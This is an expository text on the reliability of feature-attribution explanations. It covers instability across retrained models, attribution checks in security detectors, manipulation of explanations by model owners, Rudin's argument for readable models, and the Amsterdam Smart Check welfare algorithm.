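The theorem, the table and the survey all concern an input's importance over a whole data set, measured as the average length of its bars across many cases. A reviewer has a chart for only one case. Caraker and colleagues argue that single-case rankings are on average at least as unstable as rankings over a whole data set, because averaging over cases smooths out some of the variation between models. Their argument assumes that the gap between two inputs is the same for one case as for the average, which is often untrue. For example, an applicant with very high debts and an ordinary income may get the same top reason from every model.

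Their most direct evidence is a simulation of 10,000 loan applications whose inputs included five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which of 25 models produced the chart. Salary and bonus swapped most often. Five similar inputs make this result likely, so the figure shows how bad the problem can get rather than how common it is among real applicants.

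*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) examines the difference between the scores of two people, Robert and James. In the best-fitting model, Robert's age (22) and race (Black) both had positive attributions. In some models that fit the data only slightly worse, race had a negative attribution, but age stayed positive in all of them and could always be the most important input. The paper proposes reporting only statements that hold in all good models, and describes its analysis as a proof of concept.

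Retraining a model can change its attributions much more than rerunning the attribution method does, but it can also change them less, so a team has to measure both on its own data. Caraker and colleagues tested neural networks on the tumour data. When they reran KernelSHAP on one network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 reference cases and 4% with 200. When they retrained the network, 87% were unstable. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the charts more than rerunning did on their two smaller data sets, but less on the two larger ones.

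### Averaging 25 models and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their attributions and reporting a tie when the average gap between two inputs is small compared with its variation. This gives up completeness to gain stability. The deployed model and its scores remain unchanged.

The number of models required depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be the average gap between two inputs' importances and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. To keep the chance of a reversed order below about 5%, the team needs

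$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. In simulated data, 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%. For the perimeter and area of the tumours, an average of 25 models still reversed the order 30% of the time. The researchers report no reversals with 50, but they had trained only 50 models, so this average had little or no room to vary. Their formula requires about 120. For a pair this close, a tie is more sensible than further training.

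Five retrained models are enough for a first check, but too few to establish that a case's top input is stable. If one model in ten would give a case a different top input, five models will all agree 59% of the time, and 25 will all agree 7% of the time. Changing the random seed may also leave the model unchanged. The tree software XGBoost produces identical models when it uses every row and column for each tree, so the team should retrain on different random samples of the training data. It should keep the method, the reference and the units the same, and confirm that the new models are about as accurate as the deployed one.

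### Does it matter what other models would do?

A lender can object that only one model produced the refusal, and that models nobody deployed had no part in it. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model from a fixed pipeline can have a perfectly reproducible ranking. The objection holds for the claim that these inputs account for this model's score. An average over 25 models would be the wrong evidence for that claim, because the deployed model may rely almost entirely on income while the average shows a tie between income and the debt ratio. If the deployed model raised Robert's score because he is Black, the existence of near-equal models that would not have done so is no defence.

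The objection fails when the reason is stated as a fact about the person, such as "income is what makes this applicant a bad risk". If equally accurate models trained on the same records attribute the risk to debt instead, the records do not support singling out income. Pratama and Tseng make the related point that "attribution to a feature is not attribution to a cause". In their model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the lender's own loan grade already reflects it. It would be correct to write in a file that the model made little direct use of the default field, but not that the applicant's past default played no part in the decision.

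### One session under five retrained models

Suppose the security log records the bulk download in two columns, the gigabytes copied and the number of files copied. The team retrains the model five times on different samples of past sessions, with similar accuracy each time, and explains the flagged session against the same quiet account, which scores 0.05 in every model. The numbers are invented:

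| Model | Score | Gigabytes | Files | Both copying inputs | Night login | New device | Top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 | Gigabytes |
| Retrained 1 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Files |
| Retrained 2 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.11 | Gigabytes |
| Retrained 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 | Night login |
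| Retrained 4 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Files |
| Retrained 5 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.11 | Gigabytes |

The scores need checking before the reasons. All six models scored the session well above the flagging threshold of 0.50, so the flag does not depend on the training run. If some had scored it at 0.30, the unstable decision would matter more than the unstable reasons.

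The top input changes between models, and averaging the bars would mislead the analyst. Over the five retrained models, the night login averages 0.26, the files 0.20 and the gigabytes 0.19, so the login would come first, but only because the models divide the credit for copying between files and gigabytes. Together, the two copying inputs have the largest share in every row. The developer should confirm this by recomputing the attribution with both columns switched as a single input, since a duplicate column can also shift the other bars.

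The analyst can write two statements in the file. The first covers the deployed model: "This model scored the session 0.80. Compared with a quiet account, the largest contributions were the gigabytes copied (0.31) and the night login (0.26)." The second covers how much that result depends on training: "In five retrained models of similar accuracy, copying contributed 0.38 to 0.40, the night login 0.24 to 0.28 and the new device 0.09 to 0.11. The order of gigabytes and files changed between models, so we treat them as tied." The table does not support the claim that the volume of data, rather than the number of files, makes this employee's session suspicious.

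## Checking attributions in security work

The flagged session has three inputs, all of which an analyst understands. Detectors of malware, intrusions, stolen accounts and insider theft are seldom so simple. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) studies malware detectors using Windows programs with 56,526 inputs per file, including byte sequences, text strings and instruction patterns. Real attacks are also very rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If analysts there opened an attribution chart for every alert, nearly all the charts would explain false alarms.

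The labels in the training data are uncertain too. A past session may be labeled harmless only because a busy analyst closed the alert, so a model trained on closed alerts partly learns what analysts used to escalate. An attribution can describe such a model faithfully and still reflect only the team's old habits. Attackers also adapt to detectors. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues found that a detector of malicious PDF files relied heavily on JavaScript, and pointed out that an attacker could hide the JavaScript or do without it.

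### Why a port number is seldom a reason

Suppose the feature attributions for an intrusion alert are largest for "destination port 443" and "2.1 GB sent". Both values will match the log when the analyst checks them, because the model got them from the same log. But port 443 carries most encrypted web traffic, and a nightly backup can send as much data as someone stealing files. To give a useful reason for a decision, the analyst has to find out which program opened the connection, who runs the receiving server and which files left the company.

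Inputs are easier to verify when they correspond to the steps of an attack. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker tries many entry points. An analyst would expect many short connections and few successful logins, and can look for that pattern in the traffic.

Analysts can also see information in an input that the model never received. Warnecke and colleagues explained a network that flags vulnerable source code. In one example, the code copies 100 characters into a space for 50, and the explanation highlights both sizes. The network could not have determined which was larger, because the software had replaced the numbers with the placeholders INT0 and INT1 before the network received the code. A programmer reading the explanation would assume that the network had compared them.

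### Six criteria and the first results

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for explanation methods in security:

| Criterion | What it requires | How they assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive accuracy | The top inputs matter to the model | Remove the top inputs and see how fast the score falls |
| Sparsity | Only a few inputs get long bars | Share of attributions close to zero |
| Completeness | The method gives a usable explanation for every possible case | Share of cases for which it can fail |
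| Stability | Repeated runs give the same top inputs | Overlap between runs |
| Efficiency | The explanation doesn't delay the analyst | Seconds per case |
| Robustness | Nobody can detach the explanation from the prediction | Review of published attacks |

Completeness here has nothing to do with bars that add up to the score. Two of the measures have short formulas. For a case $x$ that the model $f$ assigns to class $c$, descriptive accuracy is the score for that class after the $k$ top inputs are set to zero:

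$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Stability is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two runs, with top sets $T_i$ and $T_j$, have in common:

$$IS(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

The researchers tested six methods on four neural networks. Two networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDFs and one detected vulnerable code. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA, a method designed for security, only query the model. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network, use the model's internal parameters. These are the averages over the four networks:

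| Method | Descriptive accuracy, area under the curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Top inputs repeated between runs | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 35% | 0.2 s |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 29% | 180 s |
| KernelSHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 28% | 4.8 s |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.005 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.05 s |

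KernelSHAP did worst on descriptive accuracy and stability. On the Android detector that reads raw program code, with up to about 500,000 inputs per app, two runs shared less than 1% of their top 50 inputs. The researchers recommended Integrated Gradients and LRP. These methods are perfectly stable because they use no random samples, but this does not show that their top inputs would stay the same if the model were retrained. The results also don't apply to TreeSHAP, which gives exact values for tree models.

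LIME, LEMNA and KernelSHAP need altered copies of the case that get the opposite classification. In the completeness results of *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning*, Warnecke (2024) reports that on average 33% of cases had too few such copies for a good explanation, rising to 66% for one of the Android detectors. Most of these were harmless cases, because removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For one harmless app, KernelSHAP gave every input an attribution of zero. If the app and all its altered copies get the same score, zeros are the correct Shapley values, but they don't help an analyst explain why the detector let the app through.

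### What experts made of the charts

Bhusal and colleagues added interviews with security experts to such tests. Their first detector was a neural network that looks for unusual sequences of events in system logs. In one flagged sequence of ten events, the first was a routine message about receiving a block of data. Three methods ranked this message highest, while others counted it as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated Gradients, LIME and a method that removes one input at a time gave the most weight to another type of event. An expert with over ten years of experience agreed with these last three methods and said the routine message should not have been chosen at all.

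The expert is a good judge of what matters in a log, but their opinion is weak evidence about what the network used. A network can rely on a routine message when it shouldn't, and a chart that accurately showed this would look wrong to the expert.

The same problem arose with PDF malware, where a second expert would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. Choosing a method this way favours explanations that match what the reader already believes. Integrated Gradients met the expert's criterion, and its top ten inputs included no JavaScript count. Yet Warnecke and colleagues had applied the same method to a similar network trained on the same collection of PDFs, and JavaScript counts dominated the features that pointed to malware. The two teams trained their networks separately and may have prepared the inputs differently, so both sets of attributions could be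 faithful.

The third test concerned images that an attacker had altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier. The researchers fed the attributions to a second detector, which flagged an image if its attributions were spread in an unusual way. They tried two measures of spread on two image collections, and a different measure worked better on each. With the better measure for each collection, over 99% of the flagged images had been altered, and the detector caught about 94% of the altered images. This avoids the problem of interpretation, because nobody has to decide what an attribution means.

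### Tests on current detectors

Recent studies suggest that explanations changing between runs has become less of a problem for some detectors, but overlapping inputs remain a serious one. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested explanations on four collections of network traffic. When the detector was a neural network, SHAP's top inputs were identical in repeated runs, compared with an overlap of 28% in the 2019 study. Part of the difference probably comes from the data, since traffic records usually have dozens of inputs, not hundreds of thousands. A fixed random seed would also produce perfect agreement, so a team should check that the seeds varied.

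The ranking of the methods has also varied, without a consistent pattern. In the 2026 study, SHAP was the most faithful method for the neural network, with an average correlation of 0.63, ahead of Integrated Gradients (0.57), DeepLIFT (0.51) and LIME (0.28). In a second configuration of the same methods, SHAP scored 0.62 but LIME fell to −0.07, so its bars had practically no relation to what mattered. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) tested the four methods on 2,000 alerts and found DeepLIFT, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, more faithful than SHAP. A team therefore has to test the methods on its own detector with its own settings.

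Studies can also use the same name for different tests. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) applies the six criteria to intrusion detectors, but tests completeness by changing only the top two inputs in small steps and checking whether the explanation changes. Its completeness scores therefore cannot be compared with those from 2019.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, examined overlapping inputs in tree-based malware detectors. A single technique such as packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, changes its byte counts, text strings and measured randomness together. The researchers added an exact copy of each of 20 inputs. With the tree software LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06 and the copies received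 2.26, although the detector was as accurate as before. With XGBoost, the originals lost 38% on average over a series of such tests, but some groups of inputs lost more than 80% and others gained.

Mohseni and colleagues prove that under a conditional reference, $m$ equivalent inputs each get $1/m$ of the credit, and they present the experiment as confirmation. But a tree model can split on a copy only if the copy was there during training, so the detector with copies must be a different model, although they describe it as fixed throughout. The formula also predicts that the original's share will keep shrinking as copies are added, whereas with LightGBM its loss of credit levelled off at 40% to 50%, which the researchers attribute to the trees using few of the extra copies. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how trees divide their splits between equivalent inputs than about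 the conditional reference. The lesson for an analyst, as with the gigabytes and files in the retrained models, is to add up the bars of inputs that measure the same thing before ranking them.

Some newer systems replace bar charts with written explanations. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) audited 420 of these explanations, half written by the language model GPT-5.4 and half by a smaller model. Two reviewers rated 98% and almost 100% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct about the code, compared with 58% and 66% for the smaller model. A programmer can check a written explanation against the code, which is rarely possible with a bar chart. However, a correct explanation of the code does not prove that the detector flagged it for that reason.

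### What 91.4% agreement shows

*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) describes a system that scores each action in a cloud account from eight inputs, such as network address reputation, login time and request rate. The paper reports that SHAP and LIME agreed on the top three inputs in 91.4% of 500 flagged cases, and calls this "strong evidence" that the explanations are consistent across model architectures.

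Pandey and colleagues used SHAP to explain an XGBoost model trained on labelled examples, and LIME to explain an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual records without using labels. Because the models differ, agreement between the two charts can't show that either is faithful to its own model. They say that SHAP's method for trees does not work with an Isolation Forest, but this is doubtful because SHAP's documentation lists most tree-based models from scikit-learn, the library they used, as supported.

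Pure chance does not explain the figure, since two random choices of three inputs out of eight would match only once in 56 times. A more useful comparison is with a list that never changes. The data are synthetic, and Pandey and colleagues assigned the labels by ranges of a risk score, which is mainly a weighted sum of the same eight inputs. Address reputation, login time and request rate have the largest weights, and they also have the largest average SHAP values. Suppose each method names these three in 95.6% of cases, independently of the other. They would then agree at least

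$$0.956 \times 0.956 \approx 91.4\%$$

of the time, even if neither chart contained anything specific to the case. The paper's example of a single flagged event raises the same concern. Its three largest SHAP values are 0.31, 0.27 and 0.22, exactly the averages over all 8,500 records.

It is also unclear where all of the 500 cases came from. Pandey and colleagues say their results come from a test set of 1,700 records, of which about 255 would be high-risk, so about half of the 500 must have come from somewhere else.

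The figure does support the modest claim that two different detectors relied largely on the same three inputs in this synthetic data. A developer could use that to check that the models had learned what the simulation contained. It doesn't help an analyst with one flagged session judge whether the chart is faithful or whether the session is malicious. A stronger test would apply both methods to the same model and report their agreement separately for cases where the top three inputs are not the usual ones. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a system for sorting malware alerts, treats agreement and stability more cautiously, as signals that still need to be checked with deletion or insertion tests and against forensic knowledge.

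### When the detector has learned how the data were collected

A detector can be accurate in tests because it has learned an artefact, a pattern that comes from how the data was assembled. Mohammed and Zhang trained malware detectors on six mixtures of packed and unpacked programs. They then used TRUSTEE, which fits a simple decision tree to a detector's outputs over many files, and traced the top inputs back to the bytes.

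In the first mixture, all the harmless programs were unpacked and all the malware was packed. The top input in four of five runs was the text string "QQSV", which occurred in 3,018 of 4,396 harmless programs and in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. The string is a trace left by a common compiler, and packing usually hides it. After the researchers added packed harmless programs, the top inputs became fragments of digital certificates, which were more common in harmless files. These fragments remained the top inputs even when every program was packed. By the researchers' count, at least 85% of the important inputs had nothing to do with malicious behaviour.

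The results on a second collection, EMBER, are weaker. In two of three runs, the fitted tree gave a single input an importance of 1.0, a different one each time. That may be due more to the tree's small size than to the detector.

In a single case, the same artefact can look like a good reason. An analyst who sees a large attribution for a missing certificate may accept it, because honest software companies often sign their programs. Only a tally over thousands of files shows that the detector mostly separates signed programs from unsigned ones, and that a missing certificate would count just as much against an honest developer's program. The team can make such a tally by collecting attributions for many cases. Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four of their security systems this way, including a count of US letter-sized boxes in PDF files.

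The flagged session could have the same problem. Suppose the company had few real thefts to learn from, so it hired testers to imitate them, and all the testers used newly issued laptops. The model would learn to treat a new device as a sign of theft. The bar of 0.10 for the new device would be faithful to the model, and most analysts would find it plausible. To find the artefact, the team would have to notice that nearly all the malicious sessions in the training data came from new devices and ask why. It could then test the detector on real thefts from older laptops, or retrain it on sessions in which testers and ordinary staff used the same equipment. Mohammed and Zhang's detectors replaced one artefact with another, which suggests repeating the tally after any such repair.

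### When someone has an interest in the chart

Whoever produces a chart may want it to look a certain way, since a vendor wants to sell the detector and an employer may have to defend a dismissal. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can make these methods display harmless reasons for biased decisions. Warnecke and colleagues considered all six methods they examined vulnerable to manipulation, but noted that the known attacks require access to parts of the system. The organisation that runs the model already has that access, which outsiders seldom have.

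A provider can produce a convenient chart without tampering with the model. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests, because the provider can choose among many defensible methods and settings. In the earlier example, the night login had a bar of 0.30 in one correct chart and 0 in another correct chart of the same session.

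Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in another survey titled *SoK*, distinguish between a security model's users, designers and adversaries. They warn that researchers sometimes overlook that adversaries may also see explanations meant for users and designers. A security team therefore has reason to restrict who sees its charts, but whoever independently reviews the decision should still be able to see them.

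Fixing the settings in advance protects against this only if someone outside the team keeps a dated copy of them, including the number of runs and which inputs the team will group together. If the settings in a case file differ from that copy, the team has to justify the change.

Reviewers also need access to the model that made the decision. They should first confirm that it reproduces the recorded scores for the disputed case and for a random sample of past alerts. An imitation trained on the model's outputs is a poor substitute. Warnecke and colleagues found that the ten inputs ranked most important for such imitations overlapped with the original's top ten by only about 70% for an Android detector and 55% for the PDF detector. If a vendor refuses access, the case file should describe the chart as the vendor's statement about its own product.

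With access, reviewers can run their own what-if queries and do not have to rely on the ones the team put in the file.

None of these checks can show that the recorded inputs are true. To check that, the reviewer needs the original logs directly from the login and file servers. These might show that the "bulk download" was an automatic synchronisation that started when the employee first switched on the new laptop. The download and the new device would then have the same innocent cause, which none of the detector's inputs could record.

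## Deciding whether to use a directly readable model instead

Most of the checks described so far are necessary because nobody can read the model that produced the score. A team could avoid many of them by using a directly readable model, one simple enough that its formula or rules are the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should do this whenever a decision can seriously harm someone.

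### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original model, or "black box". If the imitation always matched the black box, people could use the imitation instead. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore be wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone with a single case cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

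An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

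This argument applies directly to LIME, which fits an imitation of the model near the case. It needs adjusting for exact Shapley values, which don't imitate the model but leave out information about it, so quite different models can produce the same chart. Rudin suggests calling many such outputs "summaries of predictions", a name that suits a SHAP chart well.

Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team improved performance more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again.

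Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm called CORELS found the list in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. But Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence that simple rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin's better evidence is a set of studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as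 standard machine-learning models.

Short models also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three. Another advantage is that readers can see what a short model leaves out. Rudin suspects many judges don't know that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. A SHAP chart would not show this, because it has no bar for an input the model lacks.

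Another of Rudin's examples is a points table for the risk of arrest within three years of release. One of its five lines adds a point for people aged 18 to 24, and another subtracts a point for people aged 40 or over. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%, so each point adds one unit of log-odds. A caseworker can recompute the score by hand and see how much a wrong entry would change it.

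### Validation in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's distrust of after-the-fact explanations but recommend a different remedy. They argue that current methods are unlikely to create justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They want developers to validate models thoroughly, including on data from other hospitals, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use.

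An explanation of one patient's score cannot replace validation, because it doesn't show how often such scores have been right. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the type of machine. Rudin believes that a readable model, or even an explanation, would have revealed this. Testing the network at a hospital with different machines could also reveal the problem, because accuracy could fall, and nobody would have to interpret a highlighted image. The watermarked images of cats and dogs are a reason to trust that test more than the highlights.

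Validation describes groups of patients, so it cannot reveal that someone mistyped a particular patient's blood pressure. A doctor might notice that error in a points table or even a bar chart. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations against critics of their reliability. A hospital that uses a readable model, such as a points table, can also validate it.

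### What becomes exact in an additive model

In an additive model, each input contributes its own amount, whatever the other inputs are:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the term for input $i$, which can be a curve of any shape. Switching an input from the reference to the case changes only its own term. The input therefore adds the same amount in every order, and its marginal Shapley value is

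$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

which is the input's own term minus the average of that term over the reference. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that marginal Shapley values recover additive models in this way even if the inputs depend on each other. Conditional values don't, since they can credit an input that has no term at all, as they did with the night shift.

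Removing the term 0.40ND makes the running example additive:

$$f = 0.05 + 0.10N + 0.15D + 0.10V$$

The flagged session now scores 0.40. Compared with the quiet account, the bars equal the what-if changes:

| | Original model: bar | Original model: fall in score without it | Additive model: bar | Additive model: fall in score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night login (N) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
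| Bulk download (D) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New device (V) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The attribution bars still depend on the reference, and the bar for the night login would drop to 0 if the analyst compared the session with a night-shift account. But the analyst no longer needs the bars, because the formula gives 0.10 for a night login without any reference. If an input is an amount, its curve also shows what a slightly smaller value would do, which an attribution chart alone cannot reliably show.

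Many additive models, including logistic regression, sum the contributions of their inputs in log-odds. The bars showing those contributions are exact in those units, but an input's effect on the probability still depends on the other inputs.

Deleting the interaction term lowers the session's score to 0.40, below the flagging threshold of 0.50. But a developer would retrain the model without interactions rather than just delete the term. If all eight kinds of session are equally common, the best-fitting additive formula is −0.05 + 0.30N + 0.35D + 0.10V. Its score is off by exactly 0.10 for every session, and it gives the quiet account an impossible probability of −0.05. It still flags the same two kinds of session as the original. The formula therefore works just as well for a team that only needs flags, but a team that reads the scores as probabilities should reject it.

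The team could also keep the interaction and show it. The original formula has only five numbers, and an analyst can read the 0.40 for a night login with a bulk download directly from it. The three bars contain less information. Bordt and von Luxburg's extended Shapley values, which have separate entries for pairs, recover the formula's 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40.

### Replies to Rudin

Some tasks seem to need complex models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* mentions image recognition and genetic prediction, where the number of inputs is enormous and developers expect black boxes to do better. The Windows malware detectors had 56,526 inputs, and nobody could read a formula with that many terms, even an additive one. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision but argues that developers can build some readability into those models too. Rudin had not come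 across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but this is one researcher's experience up to 2018, mostly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. A team still has to test whether its own task needs one.

Readable models are also harder to build. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and choosing meaningful inputs requires people who know the field. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

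Correlated inputs cause problems in readable models too. Suppose the log has two identical columns for the bulk download. The terms $0.15D_1$, $0.15D_2$ and $0.05D_1 + 0.10D_2$ all give every session the same score, so retraining can shift the weight from one column to the other. An algorithm that favours short models will probably drop one of the columns, and an analyst may then conclude that the dropped column is irrelevant to theft. The formula describes the deployed model exactly, but it is no better than an attribution chart as evidence about which input matters in the world.

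### When people see the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a visible formula helps people use a model. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two or eight inputs, and all participants who had a model got the same predictions.

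Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than other participants did, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected these prices less than those who could not.

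Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd floor plans. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model's, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the gap between those who could see the formula and those who couldn't nearly disappeared.

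The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so professional reviewers might do better. The experiments tested the effect of displaying a model's formula. They provide little evidence about whether to use a readable model, because the "black box" groups also had one but couldn't see inside it. A team can use a readable model for its decisions and audits without showing every coefficient beside every case.

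The benefit of fewer inputs may depend on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants tried to identify the more accurate model from explanations. The simplest explanation method worked best, but the number of inputs had no detectable effect.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried a readable model on people applying for welfare. Its Smart Check system selected applications for investigation, during which officials can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Investigative journalists obtained the code and analyzed the system in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a curve for each input and can add terms for pairs of inputs. Smart Check flagged applications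 that scored above 0.56. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They did not include gender, nationality or age.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city wrote before it had the pilot's results, caseworkers received a label, "worthy of investigation" or not, and could see which data had led to it. The entry doesn't specify whether the data appeared as bars, numbers or sentences. One employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to prevent over-reliance.

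Before the pilot, investigators re-examined applications that the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
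| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city had chosen the second row as its measure of fairness. The model treated foreigners worse by that measure, although a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Nobody could have read these figures off the 15 curves, because nationality was not an input, so the city needed outcomes for each group. It then gave some training cases more weight than others, which removed most of the difference by nationality.

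In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model mostly led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' flags had been.

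openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports instead that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance. Lighthouse Reports' version deserves more weight because it comes with published counts, which city staff produced by running the journalists' tests on the real data. Even so, the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The sources also disagree about the comparison itself. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old procedure during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications in parallel.

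The sources agree that Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the system did not discriminate. The city went back to selection by caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Openness about the model did help people challenge it. A council of welfare recipients and advocates objected to the use of birth year, and the city removed age from the inputs. Journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person.

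But a readable model can state the errors in its training data very clearly. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, with labels that the city admitted were open to interpretation. More than half of these cases carried the label "worthy of investigation", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in practice, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of

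$$\frac{0.56 \times 0.07/0.50}{0.56 \times 0.07/0.50 + 0.44 \times 0.93/0.50} \approx 8.7\%$$

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have dealt with the excess flags. It considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

### Choosing between two models

Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A team can adopt the weaker rule without waiting for a law, but it has to make a serious attempt to build a readable model.

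Both models should learn from the same training cases and face the same later cases, with the same number of alerts. Because thefts are rare, the team should count the thefts each model catches instead of its overall accuracy. Suppose there are 200 known thefts among the test cases. The complex model catches 150 and the readable one 144. Both catch 136 of them, so 14 are caught only by the complex model and 8 only by the readable one. The difference is 6, and a rough margin for chance is

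$$2\sqrt{14 + 8} \approx 9.4$$

The difference is within the noise, so the team should prefer the readable model. But the same figures are also consistent with the complex model truly catching about 15 more thefts. The team should decide before the test how many extra missed thefts it would accept, and collect more cases if the margin of error is too wide to rule that number out.

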